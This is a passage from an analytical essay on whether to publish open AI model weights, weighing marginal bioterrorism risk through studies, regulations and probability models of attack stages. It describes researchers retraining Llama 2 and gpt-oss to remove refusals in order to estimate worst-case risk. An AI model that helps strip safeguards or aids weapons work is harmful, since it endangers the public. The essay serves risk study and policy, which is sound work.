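Gopal and colleagues then asked the altered model about whatever the participants had missed, and found that it could supply each piece. They reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour, if the user could recognise its mistakes. This is weak evidence about novices because the researchers had already worked out the answers from published sources and so, unlike novices, knew what to ask and which answers to disbelieve.

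The experiment shows how little protection safeguards offer once a developer has published the weights. Retraining the model to stop refusing cost about $200, while training the original cost roughly $5 million. But the study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it cannot show what the models added.

A few days later, jefftk (2023), a colleague at SecureBio, made the same criticism in *Public Weights?*. He thought the paper was unclear about whether its message was that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards or that existing models without safeguards already help people towards a pandemic. It demonstrated only the first. He wanted a follow-up that included a group with no language model, although outside a hackathon people can also take a biology class or pay an expert. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance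 of that at only 17%.

The co-author who replied to 1a3orn on LessWrong said the team had discussed a search-engine group beforehand and decided against it. Critics there and elsewhere also asked why anyone would run a small experiment on current models to support a conclusion about future ones. The co-author conceded that the team could perhaps have made its argument without the hackathon, but thought policymakers would have found it less clear. This suggests the hackathon illustrated the argument more than it tested it.

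Much of the dispute concerned which models the study was about. Its title and main conclusion are about future models, and Gopal and colleagues say that current ones "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which unrestricted access does more harm than good. But they also write that current models can help people judge whether a harmful idea is feasible, and their summary begins with the help that Llama 2 gave. Supporters of open models complained that people switched between the two claims and never said which future models they would allow. Their opponents replied that nobody serious was calling existing chatbots a major danger. The text mostly supports the opponents, but that makes its conclusion a forecast, which Gopal and colleagues defend mainly by pointing out that AI systems have kept improving.

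Llama 2 is obsolete, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since run trials with comparison groups. In one trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 gave no significant help with laboratory tasks, according to Transformer.

The study's answer to the availability claim has held up better. Gopal and colleagues said that the model saves people the work of finding and understanding scattered information, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that it revealed anything secret, whereas Amodei insists that Google never had all the necessary information. If Gopal and colleagues are right, a model could be dangerous even if all the information it provides is public. It might also increase the number of attackers, because someone who learns in an afternoon that a plan is feasible may decide to pursue it. The study did not measure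 this effect, which would be hard to measure, but the possibility means we cannot treat the number of people with the motive as fixed.

1a3orn raised a problem that a control group would not have solved. If a model helps mainly by answering ordinary laboratory questions, as the study's co-author had suggested, a would-be attacker can ask a closed model the same questions. Withholding the weights would then achieve little, unless closed models also stopped answering questions about biology. The co-author favoured combining safeguards with checks on customers' identities, and a company can also watch for a suspicious series of questions from one account. These measures would stop some attackers, but a careful one might well get through. So withholding the weights prevents only the harm an open model would add beyond what a closed model already allows, which is less than the harm it would add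 if there were no model at all.

### What the access test leaves out

The hackathon came close to carrying out the access test literally, since the participants announced that they were terrorists and asked for help. Meta had trained its Llama 2 model to refuse such people, but then published weights that the same people could download. The test is useful because it exposes this kind of conflict, which a developer should be able to explain.

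However, people refuse to give things to terrorists for reasons other than risk. Most of us would not lend a terrorist a car to go shopping, even if we were certain that no harm would result, because we do not want to be involved. Someone may therefore answer "no" to the access test because they do not want to be complicit, so the answer is weak evidence of how much danger X would add.

The access test also does not account for what the terrorist already has. When Gopal and colleagues chose which of the model's answers to print, they left out "information hazards", which they defined as information that could cause significant harm and is not readily available elsewhere. The access test lacks the second condition, so the LessWrong commenter's examples, paper and electric light, would fail it. A terrorist who has them is more capable than one who does not.

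We can fix this by asking whether any malicious person lacks X, cannot get it or a good substitute elsewhere, and has everything else they need, or soon will. If X is paper, no such person exists. If X is Esvelt's pandemic virus, one might well exist, because thousands of people may have the skill and only one of them needs to be malicious. An AI model is harder to judge, because it can supply a little of several inputs at once, and different users would lack different things.

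Even this version leaves out the people who would use the access well. The access test implies that universities should not teach biology, since one of the thousands of people who earn doctorates in it each year might be another Ivins. Universities teach it because of what the other graduates do with their training. The same goes for open models. jefftk expected public models to become dangerous within a few years, but still thought it would be "a massive loss of potential" if everyone could reach AI only through a few cautious, heavily regulated companies.

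Gopal and colleagues do better than the bare test when they compare powerful models to nuclear reactors. They point out that societies don't give everyone access to a reactor, even though open experimentation might well improve the design. They accept that withholding gives up some benefits, but argue that the danger outweighs them. The comparison doesn't show that a given model is as dangerous as a reactor, but it does make clear what someone would have to show.

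### Attackers and defenders

Asking whether X helps attackers more than defenders, and by how much, is better than applying the access test. Someone made this point in the argument over 1a3orn's essay, replying to the commenter who had mentioned paper and electric light that the help to attackers should be compared with the help to defenders, not to people in general. This seems right, because a model could speed up accountancy far more than weapons research and still leave us less able to survive an attack.

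Helping attackers and defenders equally can still do harm. 1a3orn thought that if AI made all laboratory work 40% faster, including that of terrorists, the world would probably be better off. That may be true of most research, but a pandemic can spread faster than people can develop countermeasures. Gopal and colleagues point out that COVID-19 variants spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. If people did that work 40% faster, a year would become about eight and a half months, which is still far too slow.

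Amodei explains that this is because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep up with enough investment. The same improvement in a model might therefore be tolerable in one field and dangerous in another, and a developer who publishes a general-purpose model releases its capabilities in both.

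How much a release helps attackers and defenders matters because the ratio alone can mislead. Ordinary paper may help attackers slightly more than defenders, but that would be no reason to restrict it. A discovery useful mostly to vaccine developers could still be too dangerous to publish if it gave a few people a realistic chance of killing millions. The calculation should also include the many people who benefit in ways unrelated to defense, such as cancer patients who receive better treatment.

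Restricted access can also help defenders. Vaccine developers could work with a dangerous sequence that is withheld from everyone else. NTI has recommended that only verified users have access to the riskier biological design tools, Transformer reports. Where such arrangements work, a supporter of release can count only the benefits that publication adds to them, just as an opponent can count only the harm it adds. For open-weight models, the added benefits include independence from a few companies, which no system of verified access can provide. jefftk gave up that independence with regret, and saw no alternative unless someone invents safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

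## The case for measuring what a release adds

People can agree that only the harm and benefit a release adds should count without knowing how large either is. We may know that an attacker could find the same information elsewhere but not how much longer that would take, or that most attackers lack laboratory skill but not how many will overcome that obstacle. A third group of writers therefore wants to estimate the increase in risk before deciding whether to release.

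An estimate of what a release adds means little without its baseline. Suppose the chance of a certain attack in a given year is 1% if attackers have only the internet, 3% if they can also use closed AI models, and 4% if a developer publishes a model's weights. Publication then adds three percentage points compared with the internet but only one compared with closed models. If better safeguards on the closed models cut the 3% to 1.2%, publication would add 2.8 points compared with closed models, even though the open model had not changed. Two people can therefore give very different figures for the same release and both be right, because they are using different baselines.

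### Why software flaws are different

Shevlane and Dafoe offered an early framework for this kind of estimate. They asked whether publishing a piece of research would do more to promote its misuse or to prevent it. They left out every other benefit, so research that does badly on their framework might still be worth publishing for its contribution to medicine or the economy.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the two questions about attackers described earlier, whether they would have the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Attackers might have it anyway because another research group is about to publish it, and researchers often use this to excuse their own publication. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this excuse because every group in a field could use it, and then all of them would publish. They would have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This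 rule is sensible, but it departs from a strict estimate of consequences, because withholding will achieve little if a rival really will publish next week.

Whether attackers could use the knowledge depends partly on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that could almost have made the discovery themselves, while code helps less skilled ones. Trained weights help people who could not have afforded the training. Even defensive research can help an attacker, since someone who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it.

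Defenders may gain from the publication too, if a good defence is possible and they can get it to everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because flaws are in constant supply and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. So there is a good case for disclosing a flaw once the company has had time to prepare a patch.

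Shevlane and Dafoe show that this case weakens quickly in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and he acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Knowing how to make a virus does not guarantee that anyone can protect people from it, as the lack of an HIV vaccine shows, and the blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

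Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often more like these cases than like software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They support this with well-chosen examples but do not say how much weight each factor should get.

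They also advise against judging a paper by its current weaknesses. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics objected that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem.

### Six steps, applied to the SecureBio study

Kapoor and colleagues also borrowed from computer security, taking its method for analysing threats but not its conclusions about disclosure. They used their six-step framework to score seven studies of how people might misuse open models, including the 2023 study in which Gopal and colleagues had volunteers play terrorists.

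An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources. Gopal and colleagues did this clearly. They worried that untrained people could obtain and create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

The second step is to assess how great the risk already is without open models, and the third is to assess what already protects people from it. Kapoor and colleagues marked the second step absent because they found no analysis by Gopal and colleagues of how a lone individual or a small group might attempt bioterrorism without an AI model. They gave partial credit for the third because Gopal and colleagues had mentioned people's immunity to older viruses and the limited number of researchers able to assemble influenza, but not controls on buying raw materials or on machines that make DNA.

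The fourth step is evidence of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues marked as absent from the study for two reasons. The better-known reason is that the study made no comparison with the internet. They also objected that it assumed closed models were safer without examining whether attackers could get around their safeguards.

The fifth step is to consider how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and compulsory insurance for developers, but Kapoor and colleagues marked the step as absent because there was no evidence that these measures would work, especially against well-resourced attackers.

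The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues marked this step absent too. They wanted to know how Gopal and colleagues expected models to improve. They also asked whether developers could already adapt existing models to help cause new kinds of pandemic, which would raise the marginal risk, and how much the internet could help an attacker, which would lower it.

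The study completed one step, partly completed another and missed four. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot show on its own that open models increase the risk. The score seems a little harsh for a paper whose main conclusion was about future models, since nobody in 2023 could have tested those. However, Gopal and colleagues could have said more about what they expected these models to do and why.

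Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The complete one, on computer-generated sexual images of children, found that open models added to the harm. Its researchers could measure how much of this material was circulating and trace most of it to an open model, Stable Diffusion. The framework therefore does not always favour release, even though several of the people who did the scoring worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

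Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two kinds of misuse. They thought open models added considerable risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent, because non-experts could now do this to a specific person and many already had. They thought the added risk from people using models to find software flaws was low, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix them. This second judgement, from February 2024, depends on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, so it needs rechecking as models improve.

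In both cases where open models clearly added to the harm, the harm was already happening and researchers could observe it. Nobody can study pandemics this way. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot deal with unforeseen risks and does not weigh risks against benefits, so a developer could complete all six of its steps and still not know whether to publish.

### The US government adopts marginal risk

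In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, handled the report and received 332 public comments. Most of those who commented on the method favoured assessing marginal risk. They ranged from Meta, which publishes model weights, to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

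NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. This is a demanding test. If closed models are badly protected, for example, an open model can give attackers a lot of help and still add little marginal risk.

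NTIA anticipated this problem. It wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives, but it denied that the existence of unsafe systems made it wise to publish another equally unsafe one. It thought governments should manage the risks of both open models and their alternatives. So a finding of low marginal risk shows that restricting the open model alone would achieve little, but the overall risk may still be high.

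NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) concluded that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, quotes the recommendation that the government "should not restrict" the wide availability of weights "at this time". NTIA wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

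In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, another chapter of the report, NTIA calls quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of how well future models will perform. It suggests watching for early warnings instead. The best closed models can provide some, because open models usually catch up within months or years. Some commenters put the gap at six months to a year, and others at about a year and a half. Careful testing of closed models would therefore give a government some idea of what the public would soon be able to download.

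### An availability claim written into law

California has since written a version of the availability claim into law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their most powerful models, whether open-weight or closed, and publish summaries of the results.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, for example by providing "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. But it excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad range of data). Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to an analysis for the California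 Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act contains the same exclusion word for word (bill text, New York State Senate). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The match is weak evidence that the wording is good, because New York took much of its text from California. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

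The exclusion clearly bars a developer from citing a rival's AI model as the public source, so the release of one dangerous model does not excuse the release of the next. But if someone posts a model's answers on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model.

The law is much less clear about information that is public but scattered. Suppose every fact in an attack plan is public, but the facts are spread over fifty papers and a model puts them together in the right order. Each fact is available elsewhere in a similar form, but the plan is not. The law's definitions do not settle whether "information" means the individual facts or the whole plan. Gopal and colleagues thought the danger lay in saving people the work of finding and understanding scattered material. If "information" means the individual facts, a developer could leave that danger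 out of its assessment.

The second reading fits the purpose of the law better. An expert who assists with a project does more than recite facts, and when a model works out why a particular experiment failed, its answer may not exist anywhere else. But developers carry out the assessments themselves, so in practice they will be the first to choose a reading. They will also have to decide whether information in an expensive journal or a specialist library is "publicly accessible".

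No similar exclusion covers the bottleneck claim. A developer who thinks attackers would get stuck in the laboratory would have to argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to the harm. Whether a contribution is material depends on how large it is, so the developer would still have to estimate what the model adds.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such an estimate before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company investigated whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices enough additional help to create known biological threats. The first question is about how dangerous the model is,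 and the second is about how much it adds to other open models.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is not very informative when users can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This is roughly the attacker in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

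OpenAI compared the retrained model with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below High. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the most capable open model, though on some tests its lead was within the margin of error. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

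In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference. The model scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what people could do with open models in biology, but judged the marginal risk small. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

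This was a much more serious attempt to measure marginal risk than the 2023 study, but its baselines were imperfect. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. This exaggerates what gpt-oss added and makes their conclusion more cautious. In biology, they also used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, because they assumed that an attacker could get round a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards do stop some attackers, this comparison understates what an open model adds.

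Wallace and colleagues also tested models rather than people, mostly with harmless questions that stood in for the difficult steps of an attack, so a high score does not show that a novice could use the answers. They admit that they ignored other differences between models, such as how easy each is to run and how often it makes things up. They describe the attacker and are candid about uncertainty, but they write little about how likely such attacks already are or what existing defences would stop, so their analysis is incomplete by the standards of Kapoor and colleagues.

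The results apply to the models of mid-2025. OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since many small increases could add up.

### When nobody has found any added risk

The most serious objection to relying on measurement is that people may treat a lack of evidence that a release adds risk as evidence that it adds none. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, told NTIA that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". That may have been right, but if governments restrict nothing until the evidence is in, and developers take this as permission, then a model becomes easier to release the less anyone knows about its risks.

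If releasing an open model turns out to be a mistake, the developer cannot undo it, because people will already have copies. NTIA acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after developers have released others with the same capabilities. Researchers were able to show that open models added to the harm from sexual images because there were already victims. If governments required the same kind of proof for pandemic risk, they might not be able to restrict a model until a pandemic had happened.

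Small experiments strengthen the temptation because they easily produce reassuring results. If 30 people attempt a task with a model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be good enough for an ordinary product, but a far lower rate would be alarming if the task were building a weapon that could kill millions.

A supporter of measurement can reply that this is a reason to measure better. A lack of evidence does not show that a model is dangerous either, and a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Some evidence can be gathered before any disaster happens. Governments can test closed models before open ones catch up, and developers can look for the worst uses of their own models before publishing them, as OpenAI did. Finding no danger is evidence of safety if the search would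 very probably have found one, but the absence of evidence means very little if nobody has looked or the search was unlikely to find anything.

This answers much of the objection, though it works better for a model's capabilities than for how people will use them. A developer cannot test before release how many people will want to misuse the weights or how long they will persist. It can at least decide in advance which results would stop a release, so that disappointing evidence is harder to explain away. OpenAI had a definition of High to apply, but it had much more room for judgement in deciding, after seeing the scores, whether gpt-oss would "significantly advance" open models in biology.

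## How necessary inputs combine

Defenders of release and advocates of withholding disagree partly because they make different assumptions, usually unstated, about how necessary inputs combine. If inputs combine so that improving anything except the bottleneck achieves nothing, premise 5 of the release argument is true, but it is false under most other ways of combining them.

In an invented example, an attack has four stages: planning, understanding the technical literature, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Their chances of success are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, so laboratory work is the bottleneck. Someone proposes to publish an explanation of the literature that would raise the second figure from 0.5 to 0.9 and leave the others unchanged.

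### The minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, the scarcest input alone determines the result. In the nineteenth century, Carl Sprengel and Justus von Liebig applied this rule to crops. A plant short of phosphorus will not grow better with more nitrogen. Economists use the same rule for goods that need inputs in fixed proportions. A workshop with ten frames and twelve wheels can build six bicycles, and ten more frames would not let it build a seventh.

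Eliyahu Goldratt based a theory of management on this idea in *The Goal*, his 1984 novel about a factory. According to his theory of constraints, very few constraints limit what an organisation can achieve at any time, so managers who speed up everything else mostly waste their effort.

If the four stages of the attack combined like this, the result would be 0.05 both before and after publication. The explanation would not help the attacker, and the bottleneck argument would be valid.

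The rule works best for quantities. If a weapons programme has to produce something in bulk, its slowest stage limits how much it can make in a month, and a better protocol for another stage will not change that. But the attacker may be able to move time or money to the bottleneck. Suppose a team has 100 days and spends 40 of them on the literature and 60 in the laboratory. If an AI model cuts the reading to 10 days, the team has 90 days for the laboratory, which is 50% more. Goldratt similarly advised managers to find the constraint and reorganise everything else around it. So the conclusion that help elsewhere does nothing also requires that attackers cannot use what they save at the bottleneck.

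Even for crops, there is an alternative to the minimum rule. Arthur Wallace proposed multiplying the growth factors together, so a crop with half of what it needs of each of three factors would reach 12.5% of its best growth, compared with 50% under the minimum rule.

### The product rule

Multiplication is also the natural rule for an attack in which every stage has to succeed. The standard economic model of such processes comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer describes a firm whose product requires n tasks. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that we can expect to survive that worker's task. Leaving out capital, expected output is

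n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm cannot make up for low quality with greater numbers, since two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one.

In the invented attack, the chance of success before publication is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0045, or about one in 220. After publication it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0081, or about one in 120. Publication raises the chance of success by 80%, although the laboratory work is as hard as before.

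This does not depend on the particular numbers. If a release raises the chance of completing one stage from p to p′ and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies the chance of completing the whole attack by p′/p, because the probabilities of the other stages cancel out. Even if the laboratory work were a thousand times less likely to succeed, the release would still increase the attacker's chances by 80%.

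The bottleneck argument is nevertheless partly right. No probability can exceed 1, so improving a stage that succeeds with probability p can multiply the attacker's overall chance of success by at most 1/p. Planning is already at 0.9, so improving it can raise that chance by at most 11%. Perfect knowledge of the literature could double it, while perfect laboratory skill could multiply it by 20. An attacker who could fix only one thing would gain most by fixing the bottleneck, and a release that helps with something most attackers already find easy adds little to their chances.

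The absolute gain also stays small while other stages are hard. Publication adds 0.0036 to the chance of success, and even a perfect explanation could not raise the total above 0.009. If the chance of completing the laboratory work were zero, the total would remain zero whatever anyone published. The uranium example is so persuasive because someone with no way of getting refined uranium is in that position. With enough attackers, though, the difference between a chance of one in a thousand and no chance at all matters.

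Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the product rule to biological attacks, which they divide into six stages, from ideation to evading detection. They define each stage's probability as the chance of success given that the attacker has completed all the earlier stages, so multiplying the probabilities is exact even if the stages are not independent. They conclude that a very large improvement at the informational stages may do little for an attacker who is still very unlikely to complete the physical ones. They also warn that this limit is temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised biological tools are already lowering the physical barriers.

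This is reasonable as a statement about absolute risk. But Anterola and colleagues also sketch a shared danger threshold for AI companies, which would count a model's help only if it were concentrated at the hardest stages, because they think help at the informational stages would leave the chance of success unchanged. That is the minimum rule, and it contradicts their own formula. Under the formula, a model that doubled an attacker's chance of getting through the planning stage and changed nothing else would double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. They may mean that current models already help with planning about as much as any model could, so the next one would add little. Even so, the help already given would count in any comparison with a world without AI.

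Small improvements at several stages multiply too. If a model raised each of the four chances by a tenth, the overall chance of success would rise by 46%. This matters for a general-purpose model, which may help a little at every stage without removing any single obstacle. Counting the stages at which a model helps is therefore a poor way to estimate its effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes a similar point about employment, where the share of steps that AI can perform may be a misleading guide to its effects if the steps depend on one another.

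The product rule also implies that publication adds more to a stronger attacker's chance of success. Similarly, in Kremer's model, improving one worker is worth more to a firm whose other workers are better, which is why good workers end up together. For both the original attacker and a team whose chances are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, publication increases the overall chance of success by 80%. But it adds 0.23 to the team's chance and only 0.0036 to the original attacker's, so the team's absolute gain is 64 times larger. A team that good in the laboratory may not need help with the literature, but teams that do are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

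### A formula that contains both rules

Economists can treat both rules as special cases of the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, with weights a₁ to aₙ that add up to 1, it is

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the smallest input, which gives the minimum rule. As σ approaches 1, Y approaches the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight. With four equal weights, this limit is the fourth root of the ordinary product, so it rises and falls with the product but by smaller percentages. If σ is above 1, an attacker could make up for having none of one input by having more of the others, so no single input would be necessary.

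Here is the invented attack again, with equal weights:

| Elasticity σ | Before publication | After publication | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (minimum rule) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 3.3% |
| Approaching 1 (fourth root of the product) | 0.259 | 0.300 | 15.8% |

The figures in the last row, raised to the fourth power, are 0.0045 and 0.0081. The middle row is an index of how well the attacker is doing, not a probability, but it shows that a defender of release can make the moderate claim that improving a plentiful input helps only a little when inputs are poor substitutes for each other. The improvement has no effect only in the extreme case where inputs cannot substitute for each other at all.

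In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this formula, with σ below 1, to study economic growth. In their model, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks limit it. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, they expect annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075. They also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken over no further tasks. This estimate is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Still, if attacks are at all similar, we should worry more about models starting to help at stages where they are now useless than about them getting even better at explaining the literature.

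The risks of AI could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. An economy needs nearly all of its links to work, whereas an attacker can do a lot of damage by breaking one, for example by hacking the financial system.

Attackers can also have a choice of routes within a stage. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, even though the tasks themselves are complements. Anterola and colleagues make a similar distinction for biological attacks, in which they think an attacker may have several ways of acquiring materials or delivering the result. If the routes are independent and have chances r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

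1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Suppose the 0.2 for materials in the invented attack covers only one route, and a second, independent route has the same chance of success. The chance of obtaining the materials by at least one route is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the attack's total chance of success rises from 0.0045 to 0.0081. This happens to be the same increase that came from publishing the explanation. Anyone who calls materials a bottleneck after looking at one supplier may therefore have underestimated the risk. But an expert's estimate for the whole stage may already include the alternatives, in which case we should not count them again.

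### Shares of difficulty

People who make bottleneck claims often talk about difficulty rather than probability. They might say that knowledge is 10% of the problem and laboratory work is the rest. Even then, under the product rule, publishing the knowledge can increase the risk by much more than 10%.

To see why, we can measure the difficulty of a stage as −log p, where p is its chance of success. Difficulty is zero when success is certain and rises as success becomes less likely. Because the chances multiply across stages, the difficulties add. In the invented attack, planning accounts for 2% of the total difficulty, the literature for 13%, materials for 30% and laboratory work for 55%. Publication removes most of the literature's share, about 11% of the total, which is enough to raise the chance of success by 80%.

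In general, if the chance of total success is P and a release removes a share s of the difficulty, the new chance is P^(1 − s). With P at one in a million:

- removing 0.1% of the difficulty raises the chance by about 1.4%;
- removing 1% raises it by about 15%;
- removing 10% roughly quadruples it.

On this measure, the 0.1% in *Propaganda or Science* would add only slightly to the danger. But that conclusion depends heavily on the number, which the essay offered as a hypothetical. Someone who thinks knowledge is a tenth of the difficulty can agree that it is far from being the bottleneck and still expect publication to make the attack about four times as likely to succeed.

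The multiplier also grows with the difficulty of the whole project. Removing 10% of the difficulty multiplies a chance of one in ten by 1.26, a chance of one in a thousand by 2 and a chance of one in a million by 4. In absolute terms, the last chance rises only to four in a million, which fits the usual view that a little help cannot change a nearly impossible project.

People may think of difficulty in terms of time rather than logarithms, but the two measures often give the same answer. If an attacker has the same chance of giving up or getting caught on each day of a project, the chance of lasting to the end falls exponentially with the project's length, so cutting 10% of the days removes 10% of the logarithmic difficulty. A share of the monetary cost is harder to interpret, because a 10% saving may not matter to an attacker with a large enough budget but may decide whether one with slightly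 too little can go ahead. We therefore can't infer much about risk from a share of difficulty without knowing whether difficulty was measured in logarithms, time or money.

### When attackers lack different things

So far we have considered one attacker, or one type of attacker, at a time in each calculation. Because would-be attackers differ, a release can increase the danger even if we apply the strictest rule to each of them.

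Suppose that nobody can carry out a certain attack without both knowledge and materials. Of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 lack both, 60 lack only knowledge and 40 lack only materials, so at present none of them can attack. If someone publishes the knowledge, 60 of them can. The release makes no difference to the other 940, and a researcher who interviewed the whole group would correctly report that for most of them knowledge was not the sole obstacle. (Someone who then released the materials too would enable the other 940, though releasing materials alone would have enabled only 40.)

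Now swap the 60 and the 40, so that materials are the bottleneck: 40 people have materials and 60 have knowledge. After publication, the 40 people with materials can attack. How many of them publication has enabled depends on how many already had the knowledge:

- If all 40 did, they could attack anyway and publication enables nobody.
- If having one input is unrelated to having the other, we should expect two or three of the 40 to have had both already, so publication enables about 38.
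- If none did, publication enables all 40.

The minimum rule applies when the overlap is complete, and the product rule applies when the two inputs are unrelated. To tell which rule is closer to the truth for a particular attack, we need to know whether the people who could get through the hardest stage could already get through the others.

A defender of release can argue that a scientist who can do demanding laboratory work has probably read the relevant papers, because the same training teaches both. If so, publishing an explanation of those papers mainly helps people who will fail in the laboratory. This seems to me the best form of the bottleneck argument, because it gives a reason to think the minimum rule roughly applies. The argument is much weaker for knowledge that laboratory training does not provide, such as which virus would cause a pandemic, Esvelt's example.

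Counting the people whom a release would newly enable is also more useful than asking what stops the typical attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes roughly this approach. It converts capability test results into risk estimates and considers, for example, what would follow if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates. This still requires an estimate of how many of them would ever want to attack anyone, which the paper bases on historical cases and expert judgement.

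### What these models leave out

The calculations above are useful for checking whether an argument is valid, but several simplifications make them unreliable as forecasts. One is averaging the chance of success at each stage over all attackers and multiplying the averages, which ignores that people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the others. Suppose that one attacker in 100 is an expert with a chance of 0.5 at each of four stages, and the other 99 are novices with a chance of 0.05 at each. The average chance at each stage is 0.0545, and multiplying four of these gives about nine in a million. Calculating each group's chance of completing all four stages and then averaging over all attackers gives about 630 in a million, roughly 70 times higher, and nearly all of that risk comes from the experts.

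Anterola and colleagues deal with the correlation between stages in their biological model by giving each type of attacker its own set of probabilities. They admit that experts disagree about whether this is enough. They ignore the correlation in their cyber model.

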